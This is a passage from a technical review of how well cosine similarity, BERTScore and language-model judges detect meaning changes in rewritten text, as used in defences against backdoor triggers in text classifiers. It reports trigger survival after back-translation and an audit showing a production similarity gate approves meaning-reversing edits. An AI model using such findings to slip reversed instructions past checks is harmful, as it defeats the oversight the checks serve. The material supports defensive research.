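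The next step is to train a second classifier on clean data and run it on the same texts. This gives eight accuracy figures, one for each classifier on each of four sets of texts (clean, clean and rewritten, attacked, attacked and rewritten). The attacked sets include only texts whose true label differs from the attacker's.

| Comparison | What a difference points to |
|---|---|
| Untampered classifier: clean texts against the same texts rewritten | Harm done by the defender's rewriting |
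| Untampered classifier: clean texts against attacked texts | Harm done by the attacker's changes |
| Attacked texts: untampered against tampered classifier | The effect of the trigger |
| Attacked and rewritten texts: untampered against tampered classifier | What is left of the trigger after rewriting |

For back-translation, He and colleagues measured all of these except how the untampered classifier labels texts that are both attacked and back-translated. On film reviews, the tampered classifier gave the attacker's label to 79.5% of such texts. If the untampered one did so for 17.8%, as it did before back-translation, the surviving trigger would account for about 62 percentage points. If back-translation damaged the texts further, the trigger would account for less.

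Finally, people should label a sample of the flips. They should see only the rewritten text, without the original or either prediction, and have the option to answer that it makes no sense. If they choose the original label, the classifier made the mistake. If they choose the new one, the rewriting changed the true label and the classifier was right. With 100 flips, a share of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which is enough to tell a rare problem from a common one.

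The sample should include some rewrites whose predicted label didn't change, since their true label may have changed without anyone noticing. It should also include some original texts, because the readers of back-translated news described earlier missed labels even in unaltered passages.

Researchers who study attacks already collect separate ratings for meaning and labels. *BITE* (2022) rates attacked texts for similarity of meaning and for whether the original label still applies. Gan and colleagues had three people check the labels of 300 training examples from each attack, and reported the results alongside an automatic similarity score. The attack that inserted rare words had the highest similarity on all three datasets but the lowest share of correct labels, between 71% and 80%, because the attacker had changed the labels and hardly touched the texts. A reader who saw only the similarity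 scores would have ranked that attack's data best.

Human labels can also be used to test how well cosine similarity detects label changes. The AUROC measures this as the chance that a rewrite that kept its true label has a higher cosine than one that lost it. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the cosine does not help predict whether a rewrite kept its label, for the rewriting method and texts tested. At the six cents per rating that Morris and colleagues paid, having three readers label each of 200 rewrites would cost $36.

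## An audit of cosine thresholds in working software

Developers also build cosine thresholds into working software. LlamaIndex and LangChain, two toolkits for building applications on language models, include checks that grade an answer as correct at a cosine of 0.8 or discard a document as redundant at 0.95. For *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) searched code for such checks, opened 11 of the 36 candidates, and found that nine were real checks, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95.

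The audit concentrates on one check from a production system, which tests whether a rewritten instruction is still the same instruction as the original. The check subtracts the cosine similarity of the two from 1 and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 0.4, so it accepts any rewrite with a cosine of at least 0.60. A defender who accepts a back-translated text because its similarity passes a threshold relies on the same test.

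### A check that approved everything

Frias ran the check on 56 edits that broke an instruction's meaning and 15 faithful rewrites. The project already had 26 of the edits and five of the rewrites. The rest came from a separate writing session with no access to the earlier texts or the code.

The check flagged none of the 71 texts. The lowest cosine among the broken instructions was 0.832, far above the cutoff. One edit turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, and the cosine was 0.9608.

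Raising the cutoff would not have fixed this, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993 and the broken ones between 0.832 and 0.9997. In the separately written set, the broken instruction had the lower cosine in only 80 of the 300 possible pairings with a faithful rewrite (26.7%), so a stricter cutoff would tend to reject the faithful rewrites first. Frias scores the check by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of broken texts it rejects and the share of faithful texts it accepts. A check that approves everything scores 0.5. Even with the cutoff tuned on the test texts, this check reached only 0.573 on the first set and 0.550 on the second.

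The table gives the AUROC for each type of edit, which here is the chance that a broken instruction has a lower cosine similarity than a faithful rewrite.

| Edit | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Each type has only a few examples, but negation, the focus of most earlier tests, was not the worst case. Frias mentions the encoder that Truong and colleagues retrained as a possible basis for a better check, but that encoder tolerates hedges, so it could miss weakened obligations.

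### Why a reversal can score higher than a restatement

This happens because reversing a sentence can take fewer new words than restating it. Two new words are enough to reverse the drug instruction: "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness." A faithful restatement in different words might be "Don't give trial medication to people complaining of a tight chest."

Frias measures lexical overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The reversal and the original share nine of their 13 distinct words, an overlap of 0.69. The restatement and the original share only "chest", one of 21, an overlap of 0.05. In the audit's own texts, natural reversals averaged about 0.72 and full restatements about 0.06. BLEU also scores the reversal above the restatement, as it did with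 the reversed advice earlier.

People who write test sentences without thinking about word overlap will tend to produce opposites with similar wording and agreements with different wording. Frias followed this pattern in writing ten opposites and ten agreements for each of two tasks, then tested nine encoder set-ups. The AUROC for meaning, the chance that a pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine than a pair with opposite meanings, was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations of set-up and task. In the other five it was at most 0.040, or four correct comparisons out of 100. These scores mostly reflect how the test sentences differ in wording, though they make every encoder look as if it had learned meaning backwards.

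The same problem can also make cosine similarity look better than it is. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* used a language model to rewrite sentences from US federal regulations, preserving the meaning of some and changing that of others. The prompt for the faithful versions specified "only a slight wording change". Some altered versions were far-fetched, such as one that added "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances" to a sentence about fees. A plain cosine comparison reached an AUC of 0.919 on this test, probably in part because the faithful rewrites were closer in wording to the originals.

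Overlap may also explain why a one-word negation had a higher cosine than a harmless two-word insertion in the same paper's sentence about grant funding.

### Separating meaning from wording

Frias dealt with the problem by varying meaning and overlap independently. Each original sentence gets four variants, one for each combination of same or opposite meaning and high or low overlap. The variants of the drug instruction could look like this.

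| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Withhold the trial drug from every participant who reports chest tightness" (0.69) | "Don't give trial medication to people complaining of a tight chest" (0.05) |
| Opposite meaning | "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness" (0.69) | "Give trial medication to people complaining of a tight chest" (0.05) |

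Comparing the two rows within a column shows whether an encoder responds to meaning when word overlap is similar, and comparing the columns within a row shows how strongly it responds to wording. Test sets written without this design tend to contain only the top right and bottom left cells, so they can't separate the effects of meaning and wording. The HEROS dataset described earlier keeps overlap high for every edit, so it has no low-overlap paraphrases.

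The full test has 80 pairs, built from ten original sentences for each of two tasks. One task is to judge whether two hypotheses are the same, and the other is to judge whether a constraint survives rewriting. In a first, handwritten version, pairs that were supposed to have matching overlap averaged 0.721 and 0.520.

The confusion also misled Frias during the study. In all 180 comparisons, a reversal moved the embedding less than a restatement did, and for a while this was a headline claim. But the reversals had high overlap and the restatements had low overlap. When overlap was held equal, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

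### What the encoders could detect

| What the cosine had to separate | AUROC across the nine set-ups |
|---|---|
| Same from opposite meaning, in the natural pattern | 0.000 to 0.040 |
| Same from opposite hypotheses, overlap held equal | 0.490 to 0.808 (median 0.740) |
| Kept from broken constraints, overlap held equal | 0.440 to 0.815 (median 0.728) |
| High from low overlap, meaning held equal | 0.975 to 1.000 |

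All nine set-ups detected the difference in wording almost perfectly, as expected, because the two levels of overlap were far apart. Most also detected differences in meaning better than chance. The two best encoders, from the BGE and mxbai families, separated reversals from paraphrases with equally high overlap at AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90. The encoder in the production check scored only 0.535 and 0.440 on the two tasks, with overlap held equal.

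Choosing the best two of nine encoders after seeing the results somewhat overstates their performance, though the same two did well on both tasks. The differences between encoders also fit the HEROS finding that training data largely determine whether an encoder detects a reversal of meaning.

Embeddings therefore carry some information about meaning, but a fixed cutoff doesn't use it well. The best cutoffs for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. Suppose the best cutoffs are 0.90 for lightly edited texts and 0.64 for thoroughly reworded ones. A program that uses 0.90 everywhere will reject many good restatements, and one that uses 0.64 will accept nearly every reversal.

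Frias also tried five cutoffs found in software, from 0.30 to 0.95, on every encoder set-up and both tasks. Balanced accuracy across the 90 combinations ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525. The cutoffs perform poorly partly because encoders score similarity on different scales. In Tacheny's comparison, 17.5% of the sentence pairs passed a cutoff of 0.8 with all-mpnet-base-v2, 82.6% with e5-base and 84.5% with gte-base.

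This is a particular problem for back-translation, which leaves some texts almost unchanged and rewords others heavily. A strict cutoff would mainly discard the heavily reworded texts. Synonym replacement changes a more predictable share of the words, so a cutoff that human raters set for it is more likely to work.

### Larger tests on stored answers

Evidence on a much larger scale comes from programs that store a language model's answers and reuse them when a new question resembles an old one. "How do I pause my subscription" resembles "how do I cancel my subscription", but the two need different answers. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed 60,000 conversational requests and 150,000 search queries in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, with a different encoder for each collection.

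The table gives the share of requests that received a stored answer and, in brackets, the share of those answers that were wrong, calculated from their results.

| Cosine cutoff | Conversational requests | Search queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% (11.4% wrong) | 85.6% (40.1% wrong) |
| 0.97 | 72.8% (7.1% wrong) | 28.1% (16.6% wrong) |
| 0.99 | 36.1% (7.4% wrong) | 10.9% (12.6% wrong) |

For conversational requests, raising the cutoff from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of stored answers without making them more reliable. The error rates are probably overestimates, because a human check found many faulty labels among the most similar pairs. These pairs are also separate questions, whereas a defence compares a text with its own rewrite. Still, this result and the small audit both indicate that a cosine very close to 1 doesn't guarantee that two texts ask for the same thing.

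### Three repairs

Frias wrote down what would count as success, then tried two repairs and compared them with an earlier attempt. None of them worked on the separately written instructions.

| Repair | Project's own texts | Separately written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Use the mxbai encoder and keep the cosine check | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine cosine with lexical overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use an inference model instead | 0.831 (AUROC) | 0.533 (AUROC) |

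The first two rows give balanced accuracy. Although mxbai had done well when overlap was held equal, changing the encoder failed because overlap varies in ordinary rewrites and a single cutoff can't adjust for it.

To allow for this, Frias fitted a formula combining cosine and overlap, and predicted that it would pass. The formula depends on a stable relation between overlap and meaning. In the project's own texts, faithful rewrites had overlaps from 0.11 to 0.50, and the broken ones averaged about 0.65. In the separately written texts, faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so overlap no longer helped to identify them.

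The 0.750 was already fragile. The project's own set contains only five faithful rewrites, so accepting or rejecting one of them changes balanced accuracy by 0.1.

The inference model takes both texts together as input and predicts whether one follows from the other. The confidence interval for its AUROC on the new texts is 0.36 to 0.71, which is too wide to rule out a modest benefit.

Xin and Abouelseoud had more success with a small model that reads the new question together with the stored answer. Without further training, it helped slightly on conversational requests but did worse than a plain cosine cutoff on search queries. They trained it on thousands of labelled examples from each collection and tested it on later requests. Its AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.88 on conversational requests and from 0.60 to 0.71 on search queries. With its own cutoff chosen on earlier data, the trained model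 beat the cosine cutoff in all 18 comparisons across three collections.

Training helped as long as no more than about 30% of the labels were wrong. But it did harm on several years of customer-support messages, because the share of reusable answers had changed over time. A defender could train a similar model on labelled rewrites, but would need to retest it when the incoming texts change.

Another option is to check which words changed. *SemanticALLI* (2026), which describes a system for business data, gives an example of two requests for revenue by channel, one using the measure "DDA" and the other "GA4". Their cosine is about 0.96, but a separate check on the names of the measures correctly rejects the match. This works when a developer can list the words that matter, but no such short list exists for a toxicity classifier.

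### How much weight the audit can bear

Frias is the audit's only author, and one annotator labelled the pairs. With ten pairs in each cell of the design, many results for individual encoders are compatible with guessing. For example, the production encoder's AUROC of 0.32 on high-overlap constraints has an interval from 0.09 to 0.57. One language model generated the sentences, mostly short software and clinical instructions, and language models, not independent people, reviewed the main claims. The separately written texts came from an isolated session, which is weaker than having a stranger write them.

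Every cosine was far above the cutoff, so no statistical test is needed to show that the production check failed on 71 texts. It is much less certain how often such checks fail elsewhere. The code and texts are public, so other researchers can repeat the audit with more sentences and annotators.

### PAWS: the same words with different meanings

The idea that models rely too much on shared words is older, and much larger tests support it. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, start with "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words. They examined 400,000 Quora question pairs that researchers used to train paraphrase detectors. Only about 1,000 pairs had the same words in both questions, and 80% of those were paraphrases, so training on this collection does little to teach a model that word order matters.

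Two programs built new sentence pairs. One swapped words or names of the same type within a sentence and kept the result if a language model scored it as natural. The other back-translated Wikipedia sentences through German and kept the versions that shared most of their words with the original. Five people judged each pair.

| Pairs | Number judged | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions, words swapped | 14,325 | 67.2% |
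| Wikipedia sentences, words swapped | 47,290 | 87.9% |
| Wikipedia sentences, back-translated | 26,897 | 5.1% |

Back-translation and word swapping both left most of the words in place, but 5.1% of the back-translated pairs differed in meaning, compared with 87.9% of the word-swapped pairs. Word overlap is therefore weak evidence about meaning unless you also know how the text was rewritten.

The 5.1% is also one of the better estimates of how often back-translation loses the meaning. It is about a third of the 15.5% in Sun and Zhou's older experiment, though the judges there had a third option, "almost the same". It is probably too low for a defence that handles internet comments, because Zhang and colleagues kept only back-translations with high overlap and didn't use the method on Quora questions, since the translation programs handled those poorly.

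BERT trained on the ordinary Quora pairs classified 90.5% of new ordinary pairs correctly but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs built from Quora questions. About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so labeling every pair a paraphrase would have been nearly as accurate. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on the PAWS pairs to 85.0% and left its accuracy on ordinary pairs unchanged.

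BERT read both sentences together. Two simpler models encoded each sentence separately and called a pair a paraphrase if the cosine was above 0.5. With the same extra training, the model that ignored most word order went from 29.0% to 30.0%, and the model that read each sentence in order went from 34.8% to 57.6%. The models differed in other ways too, so the gap with BERT can't be attributed to the cosine alone.

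A collection like PAWS fills two cells of the two-by-two design, not one as Frias writes, because it contains high-overlap paraphrases as well as high-overlap pairs with different meanings. It leaves the two low-overlap cells empty. *Sentence Smith* adds paraphrases with much lower overlap, such as "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it" for "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it". It compares them with altered sentences that keep most of the original wording, in this case changing "you need to" to "you don't need to". The test is demanding, but it again compares high-overlap pairs that differ in meaning with low-overlap pairs that share it. An encoder may therefore fail because its scores follow the wording, or because they don't reflect the negation at all.

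### The cost of training encoders to notice small changes

Training on difficult pairs helped BERT a lot, so it might also help sentence encoders. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) tried this with four encoders in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*. They trained one version of each on 100,000 search examples. For the other version, about a fifth of the examples were sentences paired with a near-copy whose meaning differed because of a negation, a change in who did what, or a reversed spatial relation.

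They then tested both versions on search tasks that neither had seen in training, using a score that rises when relevant documents appear near the top of the results. The extra examples lowered the score by 8% to 9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a larger one, from 0.543 to 0.324. But the encoders gave clearly lower cosines to negated sentences and reversed spatial relations. The encoders improved less reliably on changes in who did what.

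The proposed reason is that one embedding has to both group texts by subject and distinguish their meanings. Search works best when texts about the same subject, including a sentence and its denial, lie close together. An encoder that achieves this by roughly adding up the contributions of the words also loses their order, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same sum. This argument comes from work on models that match images with text, and real encoders follow it only approximately.

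The size of the loss depends on the training. Truong and colleagues found that 10,000 examples were enough to improve their encoder on negation. More examples improved it further but reduced its general ability more, and about 150,000 gave the best balance. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), a study of negation in search, limited the loss by choosing the model version with the best average of negation and search scores.

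Ralev and colleagues suggest using the single embedding for search and a second model for the final comparison. The second model receives a grid of cosines between every token of one text and every token of the other. Averaging each token's best match in the grid improved search rankings but gave near-copies with changed meanings almost the same score as identical texts, because nearly every token still had a close match. A small neural network trained on the grid gave those near-copies much lower scores.

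That result doesn't yet show that the network recognizes meaning. The near-copy test contains only pairs whose meaning changed, so it covers one cell of the two-by-two design. In the training examples for this task, only an exact copy of the original counted as a match. A network could do well by rejecting every small edit, including correct synonyms, which a defender's check needs to accept.

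## Language models as judges of equivalent meaning

A common alternative now is to ask a large language model whether two texts mean the same thing, or to have it rate their similarity from 0 to 100. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) justifies this with the example of "the early Polish state" and "Poland", which can be the same answer to a question but score zero on word overlap. Such a judge reads both texts together, like the inference model that failed on new texts in Frias's audit, but it also follows written instructions, so a researcher can define "the same meaning" in a few sentences instead of collecting training examples.

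### One altered sentence in a document

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, measured how one small, known change affects a judge's score. They took a sentence from the middle of a Wikipedia article and had a program insert "not", swap "and" with "or", or replace a name or date with another from the same article. They then put zero to nine sentences before it and zero to nine after it, from either the same article or an unrelated one. The judge compared this document with an otherwise identical one containing the unaltered sentence.

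Ten options before and ten after give 100 positions. Three kinds of change, two kinds of surroundings and seven models bring the total to 4,200 settings, each tested on at least 100 documents. The models were GPT-4o, three variants of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4, an open model from Google.

All seven models gave the lowest average scores to negation, higher ones to replaced names and the highest to "and"/"or" swaps, but they differed widely in how much each change lowered the score. With the original surrounding text, the gap between the scores for a swap and a negation was 37 points for GPT-4o, 15 for Gemma and only 5 or 6 for the GPT-5.6 variants. When the document was a single sentence, the average score for its negation ranged from 18 (GPT-4o and Gemma) to 52 (Sol). Encoders, by contrast, often give a sentence and its negation a cosine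 similarity of 0.8 or more.

This is encouraging but incomplete evidence. The negation always added the word "not", so, as Aksoy and colleagues acknowledge, a judge could do well by treating any added "not" as a serious change. The test also contains no faithful rewrites, apart from a check with identical documents. It can't show whether a judge would avoid cosine similarity's failure and score an accurate back-translation that changes much of the wording above a small edit that reverses the meaning.

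Scores rose with document length for every judge. A judge that counted unchanged sentences would give a document of k sentences with one altered a score of 100 × (k − 1)/k. Terra, Sol and Gemini scored above that at every length, and GPT-4o scored below it at nearly every length. BLEU takes off far fewer points for the same change. With 20 tokens per sentence and a single "not" added in the middle, it gives 86.6 for one sentence and 99.3 for 19, while counting unchanged sentences would give 0 and 94.7.

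When the text is short, judges score a changed meaning much lower than BLEU does, but some judges' scores rise to similar levels as the text gets longer. For documents of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. With Sol, a threshold of 90 would accept nearly all of these reversals, much as a cosine threshold of 0.98 let bad swaps through in long film reviews.

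GPT-4o also gave scores up to 5.3 points lower, and Gemma up to 6.0 points lower, when the change came in the first half of the document. For the other judges, the difference was at most about one point with the original surrounding text.

Placing the altered sentence among unrelated ones raised the average score in 19 of the 21 combinations of judge and change, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that related sentences lower the score because they contradict the altered one. Denying that O'Hare is busier than Midway clashes with a description of O'Hare as an airline hub, but hardly matters in an article about the film *Goodfellas*. BLEU would give the same score in both cases. A defender's texts usually stay on one subject, so the lower scores are probably the relevant ones.

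Judges are also noisy. When the same judge scored the same pair of single sentences twice, the two scores matched exactly in only 19% to 70% of cases, depending on the model, and differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average. Averaging over a hundred documents removes most of this noise, but all of it remains when a defence scores one user's text once.

### What agreement with people can show

In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to decide whether a reworded question was equivalent to the original. Their prompt required the two questions to entail each other, with no irrelevant additions or missing key information. Two people then applied the same rules to 150 examples.

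Two raters who answer at random will agree some of the time, so the study reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. If both raters call half of the pairs equivalent, Pₑ is 0.5, and agreeing on 82% of pairs gives a kappa of 0.64.

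The judge's kappa was 0.680 with one annotator and 0.639 with the other, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.634. Researchers often call agreement between humans a ceiling, because it is unreasonable to expect a judge to agree with a person more than another person does. By that standard, this judge agreed with the annotators as well as could be expected.

The standard is too lenient, though. When two annotators disagree, a yes-or-no judge always matches exactly one of them, so it gets half credit on every disputed pair whatever it answers. If we again assume that everyone calls half of the pairs equivalent, the two annotators agree on 81.7% of pairs, and the judge's agreement with each of them averages about 83%. The disputed pairs supply about 9 of those 83 points. The other 74 come from the undisputed pairs, so the judge sided with both annotators on about 90% of those and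 contradicted both on about 10%.

Under the same assumption, a judge that always agreed with at least one of the two people would reach a kappa of about 0.82, so 0.634 isn't really a ceiling. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and three annotators graded 1,994 answers against reference answers. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.801, and several models scored slightly higher, up to 0.813. People agreed with each other more on this task, which suggests that grading answers is more clear-cut than deciding whether a rewording keeps every detail.

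To account for disputed items, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) groups items by how much people agreed on them, then compares the judge with a held-out person within each group. On three benchmarks of writing about software, such as code summaries, the best judges from the original studies scored below the matched human baseline overall.

The choice of human raters matters at least as much. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't just noise, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. The ratings behind the 0.98 cosine threshold came from paid crowdworkers,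 so a judge that agrees well with experts might not reproduce them.

Different statistics can also make the same judge look better or worse. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a judge graded sets of five answers by how much they agreed in meaning. Its weighted kappa with the experts' agreed scores, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.79, but the judge gave exactly the same score as the experts in only 66% of cases.

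### The judge against a cosine threshold

Sharma and colleagues also applied their judge to texts that had already passed a cosine threshold. A program replaced words in questions until a small language model stopped answering faithfully, and kept only versions whose Sentence-BERT cosine with the original met the threshold. The table gives the share of successful versions that the judge rejected, for two of the attacked models. These shares are recalculated from the published rates, which count rejections out of all questions tried.

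| Cosine threshold | Gemma 3 (1B) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 93% | 85% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 75% | 80% |

Each figure appears to be based on only 10 to 15 questions, and the program was searching for versions that cause trouble, so ordinary rewrites would do better. Still, most of the versions that passed a threshold of 0.99 failed a direct check of meaning.

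The judge also made the opposite mistake, accepting questions whose meaning had changed. A question counted as a successful attack only if the judge accepted it as equivalent, yet one of the published examples changes "the total number of shares of common stock" to "the total number per share of common stock". The changed question no longer makes sense, and the model reasonably replied that it was unable to answer.

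### BERTScore, cosine and a judge on the same texts

BERTScore is a compromise between counting words and comparing whole sentences. BERT turns each token of both texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. For each token in the rewritten text, the program finds the highest cosine with any token in the original, and the average of these is the precision. Recall is the same average with the two texts swapped. The score usually reported is F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A synonym can get almost full credit where BLEU gives none, but so can an antonym, because BERT often gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts.

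*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) compares BERTScore, cosine similarity from the Universal Sentence Encoder, and a language model's rating from 1 to 10. In one pair of sentences, the first calls a project "a complete success, exceeding all expectations" and the second calls it "a complete failure, falling short of all expectations". The pair received a BERTScore of 0.9644, a cosine similarity of 0.8191, and a rating of 1 out of 10 from GPT-4o.

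They contrast this with a spam message that one of their programs had rewritten. The rewrite scored only 0.8285 on BERTScore and 0.2871 on cosine similarity, both far below the reversal's scores. But the judge that accepted the rewrite doesn't look reliable here. The original urges the reader to call a number about a customer service announcement, while the new version describes an invented change to a monthly subscription that began on 1 February. A careful reader would still call it spam, but wouldn't say that the two messages mean the same thing.

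Across four collections of texts and two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the average BERTScore was between 0.80 and 0.89, the average cosine between 0.10 and 0.69, and the average rating between 6.9 and 8.6. The average cosine was lowest, at 0.10, for hateful tweets that Llama had rewritten, and Llama rated these rewrites 7.7 on average. The ratings aren't independent evidence that the rewrites were good, because the program used them to decide which rewrites to keep.

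A common problem with BERTScore is that its values fall in a narrow range. *What Comes Next?* (2026) tested 32 configurations of systems that continue illustrated stories. They scored between 8.02 and 9.08 out of 10 on BERTScore and between 3.30 and 9.39 according to a panel of language models. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.704, but a threshold on BERTScore would have to fall within about one point. BERTScore does outperform simple word overlap. *Lexara-RF* (2026), which evaluates chatbots that answer questions about data, reports correlations with human ratings of 0.18 for BLEU and 0.46 for BERTScore, though the paper's purpose-built scores did much better.

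In *HUME* (2025), the best embedding models outscored nine language models used as annotators, including on sentence similarity. However, if its sentence pairs resemble those in the standard benchmarks, the comparison leaves out nearly identical sentences with opposite meanings, which matter most for a rewriting defence.

### The prompt and the model version

Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, used GPT-4 to check whether a tampered image-captioning model still described its images correctly. GPT-4 labeled two captions as different when one had people crossing the street in front of a neon sign for a pharmacy and the other had a building with the same sign. Lyu counts this as correct, though the captions share wording such as "a neon sign that". GPT-4 also labeled two captions about a pair of young girls in the grass as different, with the girls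 playing in one and dancing in the other, and Lyu counts this as an error.

BLEU does worse on these two pairs. It gives the neon-sign captions about 22 and the pair about the girls 0 without smoothing, because the second pair shares no sequence of four words. But GPT-4's answers are hard to grade, because Lyu prompted it to answer yes if one text "contains part of semantic meaning of the other text". Both pairs meet that condition, so both answers were wrong under that prompt, though they would have been right under the strict definition that Sharma and colleagues used.

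Aksoy and colleagues measured this effect by giving Gemma the same documents with different instructions. Their standard prompt divides the scale into four bands and describes each one, largely in terms of shared subject matter and ideas. A second version omits the bands, and a third uses the levels of the STS benchmark, whose top level is only for completely equivalent texts.

| Instructions | Gemma's average score for documents with a negated sentence |
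|---|---|
| Four bands | 81 |
| No bands | 91 |
| STS levels | 64 |

With a threshold of 80, the average negated document would pass under two of these prompts and fail under the third. Removing the bands also cut Gemma's penalty for early negations from 6.0 points to 0.9. Even with the strict STS wording, Gemma rated 75% of the "and"/"or" swaps "completely equivalent", although such a swap can change who owes what in a contract.

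Under a more formal definition, Gemma listed the facts in each document as triples of subject, relation and object, and a program scored the overlap between the two lists. Pairs of identical documents averaged only 58, because Gemma listed the facts differently each time. A sentence about a ship's christening scored 33 against itself, partly because the ship was "the half-built sloop" in one list and "Stork" in the other.

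The model version matters as much as the prompt. Sol and GPT-4o come from the same company and received the same instructions, but at a threshold of 90 they would treat the same long documents in opposite ways. Sultana and colleagues had to choose a threshold of 6 for Llama, which never gave a rating of 3, 4 or 5, and 7 for GPT-4o. An encoder's threshold also depends on its scale, but a researcher can keep a copy of the encoder and use it indefinitely. When a company replaces or withdraws the model behind its service, nobody can repeat the old measurements, and a defender has to recalibrate the threshold.

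### When the judge shares the classifier's errors

A similarity score is supposed to provide evidence about a rewrite independently of the classifier. A language model's score may not be independent, especially if the classifier is also a language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, and so overrates models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same provider.

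In most of their tests, Sultana and colleagues used the same model as classifier, rewriter and judge. They read the results and found that Llama had given high similarity scores to rewrites that kept only fragments of the original, and that rewritten toxic comments had become less aggressive. One angry complaint to a Wikipedia editor lost all its swearing, and the classifier stopped labelling it toxic. The judge approved the rewrite as equivalent in meaning and the study counts it as a successful attack, but the true label had probably changed, since many readers would agree that the new version isn't toxic.

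Suppose a rewriting defence reverses the meaning of a comment, and the classifier and the judge each miss such reversals 10% of the time. Both miss 1% of reversals if their errors are independent, but 4.5% (0.01 + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9) if their errors correlate at 0.39. In those cases the predicted label stays the same and the judge reports no problem, so the defender has no sign that the meaning changed.

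The 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), where it was the average correlation between the errors of nine language models. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. For nine judges, this gives about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the confusions on those items were unjustified verdicts of "contradiction". An equivalence judge with that habit would reject faithful rewrites, and adding more judges would barely help.

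Choosing a judge from another company doesn't solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors correlated across vendors and across two different kinds of judge, and that each vendor's more expensive models had the same problem. A BERT classifier and a large language model may have fewer errors in common, but none of these studies measured that. A defender could do so by running the judge on rewrites that people have already labelled and counting how often it wrongly approves a text that the classifier also gets wrong.
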